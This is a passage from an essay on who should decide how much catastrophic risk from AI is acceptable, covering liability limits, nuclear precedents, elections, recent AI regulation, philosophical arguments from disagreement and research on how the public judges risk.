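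In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that care, and ℓ is the loss it causes. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ is as small as possible. A risk-neutral person whose wealth *y* is less than ℓ will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The model describes individuals, but Shavell (2005) expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

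The effect is enormous in a catastrophe. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion causes a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and a court would value each death at $10 million. The total damage would be $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. Suppose also that a safety system costing $200 million would halve the probability of the catastrophe.

| | Firm's estimate (1 in 100,000) | Critics' estimate (1 in 1,000) |
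|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected damages the firm would pay | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Value to society of halving the risk | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Saving to the firm from halving the risk | $50,000 | $5 million |

On either estimate, the safety system is well worth buying, but a firm that cared only about its own money would not buy it, because it would pay only one ten-thousandth of the damage. These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Shavell shows that people with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, because enough care frees them from liability. A negligence rule would not help here, because the firm would have to spend $200 million to escape an expected payment of at most $10 million.

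A government could require the firm to insure itself for the full amount. The premium would then reflect the expected damage, at least $1 billion on the firm's own estimate, so the firm would go ahead only if the project was worth that much to it. The insurer would also have good reason to check the firm's estimate. But Shavell warns that insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. His example is a power company worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant, which might skimp on inspections or staff training. And no insurer could cover $100 trillion. An insurer worth $50 billion would have the same weak incentive as the firm, because it too could lose only what it had.

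Shavell also finds drawbacks in the other remedies. A minimum level of assets would shut out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Safety regulation is only as good as its design, and a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining risk. Criminal penalties might deter executives who have little to fear from a lawsuit, but punishment is costly for society.

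Extinction would leave nobody to claim compensation, so the firm can expect to pay nothing for causing it. The executives would die too, which gives them some reason for caution. But if the technology succeeds, they may gain far more money and glory than other people, so a risk that seems worth taking to them could still be a bad one for everyone else.

### Liability caps for nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a private industry whose worst accident could cause more damage than it can pay for. American insurers in the 1950s would not cover the full risk, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million, most of it guaranteed by the government. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious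 accident the owners of all the country's reactors would contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider compensation above that sum.

The shared fund gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But $16 billion would come to only $1,600 for each of the 10 million people in the firm's example. People living near planned reactors in North Carolina challenged the cap, arguing in part that it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power* in 1978, noting that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that an operator would probably lose its plant in an accident.

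Japan did not cap the operator's liability when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, but the law required the operator, TEPCO, to hold only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and TEPCO needed government financing to pay it, so the public had to step in even though the company's liability was unlimited.

The American precedent also gives little support to a firm that wants to avoid hearings. The same 1957 law that capped the industry's liability for accidents required a public hearing before a company could get permission to build a commercial reactor.

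### Elections as the public's voice

If liability is not enough, the case for letting firms proceed depends heavily on elected governments. Friedman thought people who wanted companies to serve social aims should persuade most of their fellow citizens. Townhall similarly holds that democracy belongs in deciding who has power and how far it reaches. Both views give non-users some say. If all 10 million people in the example live in one democracy, the 8 million non-users can elect a government that bans the project. They would have power over the rules, though not over each decision a firm makes under them.

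Letting firms proceed within the law gives the public a say through elections, which already exist and give rich and poor one vote each. Elected legislatures make laws that firms must obey, and they can set one standard for every company so that a careful firm doesn't lose business to a reckless one. But voters choose a candidate's whole programme at once, so a danger that few of them put first may have little effect on the result.

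The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, only about one in thirteen ranked AI that highly, and the rest made up a quarter of all voters polled.

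"Don't care" is probably too harsh. Some of these voters may have thought the danger was distant, or doubted that any politician could do much about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Voters can respond to most political problems after a crisis starts, but with an extinction risk that would be too late.

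### What governments have done about AI

Governments have nevertheless acted before AI became a leading election issue. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who act as whistleblowers. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with these developers' budgets. The law lets the public see what a company has promised, but it does not require the company to get permission before releasing a model.

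The European Union went further with its AI Act, which places binding duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess dangers such as loss of human control and to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine companies from August 2026. Even under this stricter system, each company proposes its own risk tolerance, and the people exposed to the risk have no vote on it.

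The American federal government has relied more on informal pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reported an analysis that calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy is a serious problem for anyone who relies on elections, because voters cannot judge how well officials use a power without knowing its terms.

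In September 2026, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Outside auditors would help with the problem of firms assessing themselves, but firms can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty.

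In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. As of early December it had not become law. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. If Congress passed either measure, elected representatives would be refusing the risk on the public's behalf. If it rejected both after an open debate, a company could reasonably claim some democratic support for going ahead. That claim would be harder to make if the bills never reached a vote.

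### People without a vote

Even a perfectly responsive Congress would answer to only a small part of the affected public. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, less than 2 per cent of the world's population. An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but foreigners can influence American law only through their own governments or by persuading Americans.

Children cannot vote either, and on Bostrom's account they are among the people who can most easily wait for a safer launch. This makes the electorate older than the population it decides for, which could lead to hastier policy. But the electorate also leaves out most of the world's poorest people, who on the same account would gain most from a fast launch. National elections could therefore make AI policy either too cautious or too reckless for the people they exclude.

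## Does disagreement about acceptable risk create a claim to a voice?

Anyone who calls a policy too cautious or too reckless has a view about the right level of risk. For human extinction, informed people have suggested limits ranging from 2 per cent to one in a million billion per year. If none of them has made a mistake, a decision-maker who adopts one of these limits is choosing among reasonable answers for people who would have chosen differently. Some philosophers think this gives those people a claim to take part in the choice, even if the decision-maker has weighed their interests fairly.

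Whether disagreement about acceptable risk creates a claim to a voice depends on what people disagree about. Two people may disagree about a dangerous project because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is, how to value the possible gains and losses, how much caution is wise, or how a society should distribute benefits and dangers.

### What more evidence could settle

In the numerical example, the firm puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and its critics put it at 1 in 1,000. Evidence can sometimes settle such a dispute. The Oak Ridge measurements removed the main doubt about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air, though only years after the first test. Evidence about extinction is harder to get, because nobody can count past cases. Researchers must rely on theory, near misses and tests of parts of a system, and informed people can disagree for a long time about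 what these show.

Disagreements about value are partly factual. A clinical trial might show whether the firm's product would save 1,000 customers, but no trial could show how much the lives of people born in two centuries' time should count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who must decide whether to develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. In the baseline case, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and should develop the AI even if it is certain to end in human extinction, provided extinction comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. At that discount rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts for about 0.3 per cent as much as a year of life today. Someone who gave both years equal weight would presumably reject the conclusion, and better forecasts of growth would not change her mind.

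The planner takes nearer dangers seriously. She would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

Research can measure how cautious people are, but it can't determine how cautious they should be. It can establish that non-users would bear most of the risk and get none of the benefit, but whether that is unfair is a moral question. Better evidence could therefore settle disputes about probability, at least in principle, and some disputes about value. It would do little to resolve disputes about caution and fairness.

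### How a limit follows from values

Suppose a project brings a benefit worth *B* if it succeeds and a loss worth *L* if it causes a catastrophe, while refusing it changes nothing. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the project's expected value is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is above zero when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

A person who goes by expected value should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 per cent if she thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. If she thinks it would be 999 times as bad, her limit falls to 0.1 per cent. Two people with these values could agree on every fact about a technology with a 0.5 per cent risk, yet only the first would accept it. The firm's project would save 1,000 lives if it succeeded and kill 10 million people if it failed, so the loss is 10,000 times the benefit and the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

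The limit also depends on how safe it is to refuse the technology. Suppose humanity already faces a 2 per cent chance of the same catastrophe from other causes, and a new technology would remove that danger but bring one of its own. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the technology is worth accepting up to a risk of almost 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if refusing carried no risk. People with the same values can therefore set different limits because they disagree about how dangerous the world already is.

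### Extra caution about the worst outcome

*Expected utility* theory holds that a rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility, where utility measures how good each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory but lists four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A threat of extinction could involve all four, so rationality alone probably does not determine a single acceptable level of risk.

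The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative for people who are averse to risk, known as *risk-weighted* expected utility. The weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on where it ranks among the possible outcomes, so a cautious person can give the worst ones extra weight. For a project with two outcomes, the calculation starts from the catastrophe, −*L*. It then adds the improvement from catastrophe to success, *B* + *L*, multiplied by the weight *r*(1 − *p*) that the person gives to the probability of success. She accepts the project when

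−*L* + *r*(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) > 0.

If *r*(*q*) = *q*, this is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², a 99 per cent chance of success gets a weight of about 98 per cent. She then accepts the project when *p* is below 1 − √(*L*/(*B* + *L*)).

| Loss compared with benefit | Limit using expected value | Limit with *r*(*q*) = *q*² |
|---|---|---|
| 49 times | 2% | About 1% |
| 99 times | 1% | About 0.5% |
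| 999 times | 0.1% | About 0.05% |
| 10,000 times (the firm's project) | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

This much caution roughly halves the limit. If everyone agreed that the firm's project had a 1 in 15,000 chance of catastrophe, a person using expected value would allow it and a person with *r*(*q*) = *q*² would stop it, even though they had the same information. In the original example, however, the disagreement over probability matters much more than caution does. A person who accepted the firm's estimate would need to weight success by about *q*¹⁰ instead of *q*² to reject the project.

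In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) applies her theory to whole societies. She argues that rational people choosing principles for a society before they know their place in it should be averse to risk, and that society should therefore give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. She holds that anyone choosing on behalf of others should, by default, be as cautious as is reasonable. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued more generally that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

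A firm that accepted this default could set a limit without asking anybody. That would protect non-users better than deciding by expected deaths, but people also disagree about how much caution is reasonable, so the firm would still be choosing one of several answers. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that Buchak's method can recommend choices against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. If everyone exposed to a risk wanted to take it, it would be hard to explain whom a decider protected by refusing out of caution.

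### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Few people have stated how much extinction risk they would accept as openly as Aaronson did in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reads the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk above which a person would want to halt AI development. He counts protection from other dangers among the benefits, while Aaronson's definition includes only knowledge.

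We can't infer someone's values from their declared risk limit alone. If Aaronson goes by expected value, his 2 per cent limit implies that he considers extinction 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², the same limit implies a ratio of only about 24. The limit also applies to a particular benefit, which may shrink, since each great question that AI answers without a catastrophe would leave less to gain from a further gamble.

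Some readers took the 2 per cent limit for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, which happened to be around 2 per cent as well. He thought the race at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. New evidence about AI could refute his estimate of the risk but not his limit on how much risk to accept.

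Among 8 billion people, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson did not propose that anyone else adopt his limit. But a risk of extinction falls on everyone, so a laboratory that acted on his limit would also impose it on Kent, who would reject it.

### From disagreement to equal treatment

A technology that endangers everyone either goes ahead or does not, so people who disagree about it cannot each act on their own view. If their disagreement is reasonable, so that none of them is clearly wrong, a person who imposes her view treats her judgement as worth more than everyone else's. She cannot defend this by saying that she is right, because the others can say the same with as much reason. If she regards them as her equals, she needs a way of deciding that gives their judgement equal standing.

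The philosopher John Rawls used what he called the burdens of judgement to explain why such disagreements last. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) describes how people come to difficult moral concepts with different experiences and evidence, and often weigh the same considerations differently, so intelligent people will predictably reach different conclusions. Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano have both argued that reasonable disagreement about rights and justice entitles each citizen to an equal say.

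Laura Valentini, in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, thinks disagreement supports a claim to a voice only in some cases. She imagines friends who are late for a film and get different results when they add up a long restaurant bill. One of them, Jacopo, has an outstanding record in arithmetic. They should accept his figure, and nobody can complain of disrespect, because they all agree on what would make a figure correct. Valentini calls this kind of disagreement *thin*. In a *thick* disagreement, people also disagree about what would make an answer correct. One may appeal to God's commands and another to the greatest total welfare. They cannot hand the question to an expert, because they disagree about what an expert would need to know.

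Valentini argues that when disagreement is thin, democracy is valuable only as a means to good decisions, if at all, but that when reasonable disagreement is thick, equal respect itself requires people to exchange reasons and then vote.

By this standard, the firm and its critics have a thin disagreement about the probability of catastrophe and a thick one about whether a given probability is low enough. Ibo van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) lists nine rival principles for judging whether a risk is acceptable. By the firm's estimate, its project satisfies a principle that compares total benefits with total risks. Taken on its own, the project fails Hansson's principle, which requires the exposure to be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. It also fails Hayenhjelm's requirement that any harm be reparable. Further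 facts about the project would not settle which principle its supporters and opponents should apply.

Valentini sees a similar division of labour in ordinary politics, where elected officials decide whether reducing unemployment is a priority and often leave economists to work out how. A country could likewise let scientists estimate the risk of a technology and let the public decide how much risk to accept. This is sensible but harder to apply to new technologies, because Jacopo's friends trust him for his record, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. If the firm and its critics each name their own experts, they may agree on what would make an estimate correct but disagree about whom to believe. Non-users then have a good reason to demand a hearing on the estimate too, though the reason is that it may expose errors.

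Valentini argues that when a legislature imposes a disputed view of justice through the laws citizens share, it fails to treat those who disagree as capable of judging for themselves. A firm doesn't make laws, but her reasoning also seems to apply when it imposes a disputed view of acceptable risk.

### Hedging instead of asking

A decider might respond to disagreement by becoming less sure of her own moral view. The best-developed method for deciding under such doubt is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. She gives each moral view a *credence* (her degree of confidence in it) and multiplies this by how strongly the view supports or opposes an option. She then adds the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose she has a credence of 80 per cent in a view on which a project is mildly good, worth +1, and 20 per cent in a view on which it is a grave wrong,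 worth −10. The total is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so on this method she should stop the project even though she thinks it is probably right.

Moral hedging of this kind goes further than the consideration that instrumentalists and contractualists propose, because it takes account of people's moral views as well as their interests. But the decider uses her own credences. If she were 95 per cent confident in the favourable view and 5 per cent confident in the other, the total would be 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, and she would go ahead. People who thought the project gravely wrong would have no power to make her give their view more weight.

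She also has to choose a rule for hedging. Van de Poel gives the example of a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The official in charge has a credence of 50 per cent in a theory that gives priority to the most vulnerable, 30 per cent in utilitarianism and 20 per cent in a libertarian theory. Van de Poel scores the three policies under each theory and applies six rules.

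| Rule | Recommended policy |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Full lockdown |
| Do the same with each theory's ranking of the policies in place of its scores | Partial lockdown |
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | Full lockdown |
| Compare the policies in pairs | Partial lockdown |
| Choose the policy most likely to be permissible | No lockdown or full lockdown |
| Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest | No lockdown |

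Every policy ranks first under at least one rule, even though the consequences, theories and credences stay the same. An official who hoped to avoid taking sides in a moral disagreement by hedging would still have to choose between disputed rules for how to hedge.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness also gives enormous influence to views on which the most is at stake. Barrett and Schmidt give the example of factory farming, which kills more than 100 billion animals a year. Someone who is only 5 per cent confident that this is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation. Future generations could have a similar effect on decisions about extinction. Being 5 per cent confident that Bostrom's 10 million billion future people count as much as the living would add 500 trillion lives to the stakes, more than 60,000 times the world's present population. Most of the decision-maker's moral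 views would then hardly affect her decision.

Van de Poel mainly objects that hedging leaves the decider without a proper justification. A government asked why it had closed the schools could say only that a full lockdown had the highest score, while people would reasonably expect moral reasons. A defender might reply that democracies also justify decisions by procedure. Van de Poel answers that hedging, as its supporters currently propose it, has no democratic legitimation because it assumes a single decision-maker with her own credences. His answer seems right, and it would apply even more strongly to a company.

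He proposes that deciders deliberate instead, drawing on reasons from several moral theories and treating moral uncertainty as a possible reason for extra precautions or for decisions they can adjust later. They could use Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, in which the decider imagines each possible outcome and asks whether her decision would still seem acceptable. The method is hard to apply to extinction, because a decision that led to it would be unacceptable in retrospect on almost any moral view, however small the risk had been. Van de Poel recognises that sometimes no option will pass this test and the decider will have to look for the least unacceptable one.

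An official could also deliberate in this way without consulting the people at risk. Van de Poel's approach requires her to have reasons she can explain, which is part of what a hearing involves, but it does not guarantee them a chance to object to those reasons and receive an answer.

### When people also disagree about the procedure

Some philosophers, known as public reason liberals, draw a much stronger conclusion from disagreement. They hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person, which in effect gives every reasonable point of view a veto.

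When applied to catastrophic risk, this principle could easily protect the people imposing the danger. A government that wanted to ban a risky form of AI would have to justify the ban to reasonable people who, like Aaronson, might accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction. If the principle also covered firms that impose risks, reasonable people with limits as strict as Kent's could object to the technology. Neither developing the technology nor banning it would then be permissible.

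Barrett and Schmidt think governments should give public justification great weight but override it when the moral stakes are high. Requiring it without exception would prevent many unjust laws but also block laws needed to avert a disaster. In their more flexible version, an objection counts for more when more reasonable people share it and when they object more strongly. Millions of people with grave objections would therefore have a powerful case against a policy that a lone objector could not stop.

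They also give more weight to people inside a society than to outsiders, partly because insiders know local conditions and have their own interests at stake. That reasoning is plausible for a tax or a school curriculum, but much less so for a reactor near a border, where foreigners may have as much at stake as locals.

Critics can add that people also disagree about whether to use equal votes, weighted votes or panels of experts. If every reasonable disagreement calls for a fair procedure, people will need a procedure for choosing the procedure, then another for choosing that one. Valentini considers a related objection, that someone might reasonably reject the principle of equal respect on which her argument depends. She offers three possible answers without endorsing any: that all the main moral codes contain the principle in some form, that justifying a claim means justifying it to every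 rational person, or that Western liberals cannot think about justice without the principle. None of these need persuade an instrumentalist such as Arneson, who can respect everyone equally and still deny that respect requires a vote.

The argument from disagreement does depend on a contestable moral premise. But the regress doesn't favor the firm, because deciding alone is also a procedure, and one that non-users have particularly good reasons to reject. People can also accept a procedure without thinking it the best. Barrett and Schmidt imagine two people choosing among three laws. Both think having no law would be disastrous. Each strongly favors a law that the other considers disastrous, but both find the third law tolerable, so it is the sensible choice. A hearing may have a similar appeal to people who disagree about procedures. Someone who trusts experts can value it as a check on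 their mistakes, and someone who wants a vote can accept it as better than having no say.

Valentini does not extend this treatment to views that contradict overwhelming evidence, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, or to views that deny people equal respect. Somebody still has to decide which views are unreasonable, and a firm has a motive to dismiss its critics. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that the people who count as reasonable should largely be those with a significant chance of being right. To apply this test honestly, a firm would first have to listen to its critics' evidence. Unreasonable opinions are therefore more of a problem for equal votes, which count sensible and foolish judgements alike, than for hearings.

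### A hearing, a vote or a veto

Disagreement about acceptable risk gives people a strong claim to a hearing. Valentini observes that both a Catholic and an atheist could object to deciding abortion law by coin toss, because neither side's reasons would be heard. People at risk could make the same complaint about a firm that set its limit on acceptable risk in private, even if it happened to choose the limit most of them wanted.

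Even after a hearing, the firm could respond to every objection and still keep its own limit on risk. If some of the objections were reasonable and the firm could not refute them, its view would prevail only because it was in charge. The argument therefore also supports a vote on how much risk to accept, either by the public or by representatives the public can remove. Drawing lots after the hearing would also treat people equally, but Valentini prefers majority rule because more people can then accept the result.

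Suppose five people agree that a technology has a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the highest chances they would accept are 2, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent. They would approve the technology by three votes to two. If they voted instead on a general limit, 0.1 per cent would defeat every alternative, provided that each person prefers limits closer to her own. If each had a veto, the most cautious person would hold everyone to 0.001 per cent, overriding the judgement of four others who were just as reasonable. Non-users have the same objection to a firm that decides alone. Disagreement therefore does not support an individual veto, which would need some other basis, such as a right against risk.

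A vote on a general limit suits the argument better than a vote on the firm's project. Non-users might reject the project because it did nothing for them, which would be a conflict of interests rather than a disagreement about acceptable risk. People voting on a limit for all such projects would know less about which ones would benefit them, so they would have more reason to vote according to their judgement. Even then, Valentini holds that majorities may not override basic rights, including bodily integrity, though people who disagree about acceptable risk will probably also disagree about when a risk violates those rights.

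Disagreement about probability alone creates a weaker claim to a voice. If the firm and its critics both accepted a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need to find out which estimate was more accurate, and respecting each other's values would not help them do that. A vote might help, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 1,001 voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 26 per cent if each voter's chance is 49 per cent.

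## Can the public judge catastrophic risk well enough?

Condorcet's result favours a public vote only if voters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Critics of public participation doubt both. They argue that lay people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways and tend to make the same mistakes, so adding voters only makes a wrong answer more likely. Those mistakes can lead to deaths, because a government that spends its safety budget on the rare dangers voters fear has less to spend on common ones.

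In the numerical example, if the firm's estimate is right but voters believe the critics and stop the project, the result is a net loss of 900 lives. If the critics are right and voters approve the project, the net loss is 9,000. Voters who exaggerate the danger would therefore do less harm in this case than voters who overlook it, and anyone who thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the critics are right should stop the project.

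The public and scientists disagree about some risks. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, cite a 2015 report in which 88 per cent of the scientists surveyed considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. They argue that how a democracy should respond to such a gap depends partly on why people disagree with the experts.

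### Mental shortcuts

A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut for quickly answering a complicated question. People who use the *availability heuristic* judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This often works, but it leads people to overestimate the danger of tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and to underestimate the danger of heart disease and diabetes. People who use the *affect heuristic* judge a technology's risks and benefits by their general feeling about it. Someone who hears only that a technology is dangerous tends to conclude that it has few benefits.

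The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that experts' ratings of risk followed the number of deaths per year more closely than lay people's did. Lay people's ratings also depended on dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a risk most when it is involuntary, hard to control, potentially catastrophic or unfairly shared. A risk seems unfamiliar when it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Dread is not necessarily a bias, because some of its causes are also moral objections. Someone may fear a reactor more than a ladder because she never chose the reactor and gets nothing from it, even if she correctly estimates the deaths each causes.

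According to the *bounded rationality* theory, mental shortcuts explain most lay disagreement with experts. People want accurate beliefs but lack the time or ability to check their first impressions, so they make what Sunstein calls blunders. Good evidence supports the theory. People make more errors when experimenters rush or distract them, and those who rely on intuition are more likely to believe in homeopathy. The theory also implies that people would change their minds if they thought harder, so officials could claim to respect the public by acting on the view it would then have reached.

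The theory does not clearly predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate the risk of human extinction. Extinction is dreadful and unfamiliar, which should make the risk seem larger. But nobody can remember an example, so the availability heuristic should make it seem smaller.

### Cultural cognition

Thinking harder doesn't always help people judge risk better. According to *cultural cognition* theory, whose proponents include the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people judge a risk partly by whether the activity fits their idea of a good society. The theory classifies people by whether they prefer collective or individual solutions and how much they favour firm hierarchies. For example, individualists who respect hierarchy tend to think industry is safe, because regulating it would imply that markets and business leaders had failed. In a 2016 survey that Christiansen and Hallsson cite,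 79 per cent of liberal Democrats but only 15 per cent of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity was warming the planet.

In one of Kahan's experiments, people read a table of results from an invented study and said which conclusion it supported. When the study was about a skin cream, fewer than half answered correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. Other participants saw a similar table about whether gun control had reduced crime, and there, being good with numbers mostly helped people when the correct answer was one they already liked. It helped liberals a great deal when the table showed that crime had fallen but very little when it showed that crime had risen, and the reverse was true for conservatives.

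Mental shortcuts still explain many disagreements about risks that don't divide people culturally. In the United States, people with more scientific knowledge are more likely to agree with experts about the MMR vaccine or mobile phone radiation, whatever their worldview. A risk can also become divisive over time. Climate change was not especially divisive in the early 1990s, and the HPV vaccine apparently became so only after its manufacturer made a series of mistakes.

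AI may not yet divide people in this way. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in eleven countries. Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules for AI at work than those on the right, but ideology mattered less than the scenario they read about AI's effect on jobs. People may be similarly open to evidence about catastrophic risk, though the survey did not test that.

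### When a democracy may discount public fears

Sunstein holds that governments should "respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and would leave much of risk regulation to experts using cost-benefit analysis. Christiansen and Hallsson partly agree. They hold that where experts agree, a democracy need not act on beliefs that contradict established science. But a demand for a ban combines beliefs about facts with judgements about value. A non-user's vote to stop the firm's project doesn't by itself show whether she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, or accepts the firm's figure of 1 in 100,000 and still finds it too high for a project that does nothing for her.

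Christiansen and Hallsson therefore think governments should ideally respond to what people would want if they believed the facts. If the non-user would drop her objection on learning that the risk was 1 in 100,000, the government may discount it. If she would still object, or would ask for a safer design instead, the government should take that into account.

Finding out what she would want is difficult. Cost-benefit analysts take a risk's probability from scientists and infer the value of avoiding it from people's behaviour, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that choices made at work reveal what people want in other settings. Analysts can also use surveys to ask people how much they would pay to avoid a risk, but the mental shortcuts that distort people's beliefs about risk probably distort their answers too. Some people answer with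 zero or an absurdly large sum because they object to putting a price on public goods, and analysts typically discard their answers.

Governments therefore face what Christiansen and Hallsson call the *responsiveness dilemma*. If they follow public demands, they may act on false beliefs, and if they ignore those demands, they may neglect people's values.

Kahan and his colleagues think cultural cognition strengthens the case for listening to the public. If beliefs about risk express people's values, officials who dismiss those beliefs also override those values. Christiansen and Hallsson mostly reject this argument. They imagine people who want to restrict a chemical, come to accept that it is harmless, and still want it restricted. Their only remaining reason could be hostility to industry, which is a poor basis for the restriction. Likewise, people who accepted that a chemical was deadly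 but still opposed regulating it would be disregarding its victims. Kahan and Slovic later conceded that they had overstated their case if they seemed to want democracies to respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

The chemical example is less useful for catastrophic risks, because even the reassuring estimate is usually above zero. Someone who learns that a project's risk is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 and still objects may care more about safety than about the benefits. Christiansen and Hallsson allow for this. They find it less suspicious when people keep their view after learning that they overestimated a real risk.

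They do think cultural cognition makes cost-benefit analysis less reliable. If accepting an unwelcome fact would also change a person's values, an analyst can't predict what she would want by combining her present values with the correct numbers, so somebody has to tell her the facts and then ask her.

Computer simulations cannot yet replace asking people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey records from a South Korean panel that considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 simulated citizens for each AI model they tested. The simulations reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

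The way a briefing presents the facts can also influence how people judge the evidence, even if every fact is correct. Kahan's team showed some participants a study suggesting that geoengineering was necessary to deal with climate change. Individualists who respected hierarchy were then more likely to accept evidence that existing limits on emissions would not prevent an environmental catastrophe, presumably because geoengineering left a role for private enterprise.

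### What Australians say about AI risk

Some surveys measure how large people think a risk is, and others measure how much risk they would accept. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) is closer to the first kind. In October 2025, 25 per cent of the 3,543 Australians surveyed said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, up from 20 per cent in 2023.

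A University of Queensland survey asked 933 Australians what risks from AI they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a fifty-year delay. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by twenty years.

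The questions about delay and the 1 per cent risk gave the probabilities, so respondents did not have to estimate them. Their answers are cautious, but they do not imply a single limit on acceptable risk. A 1 per cent risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. If 94 per cent wanted AI to be as safe as flying and only half refused the 1 per cent risk, at least 44 per cent wanted that level of safety but did not refuse the 1 per cent risk.

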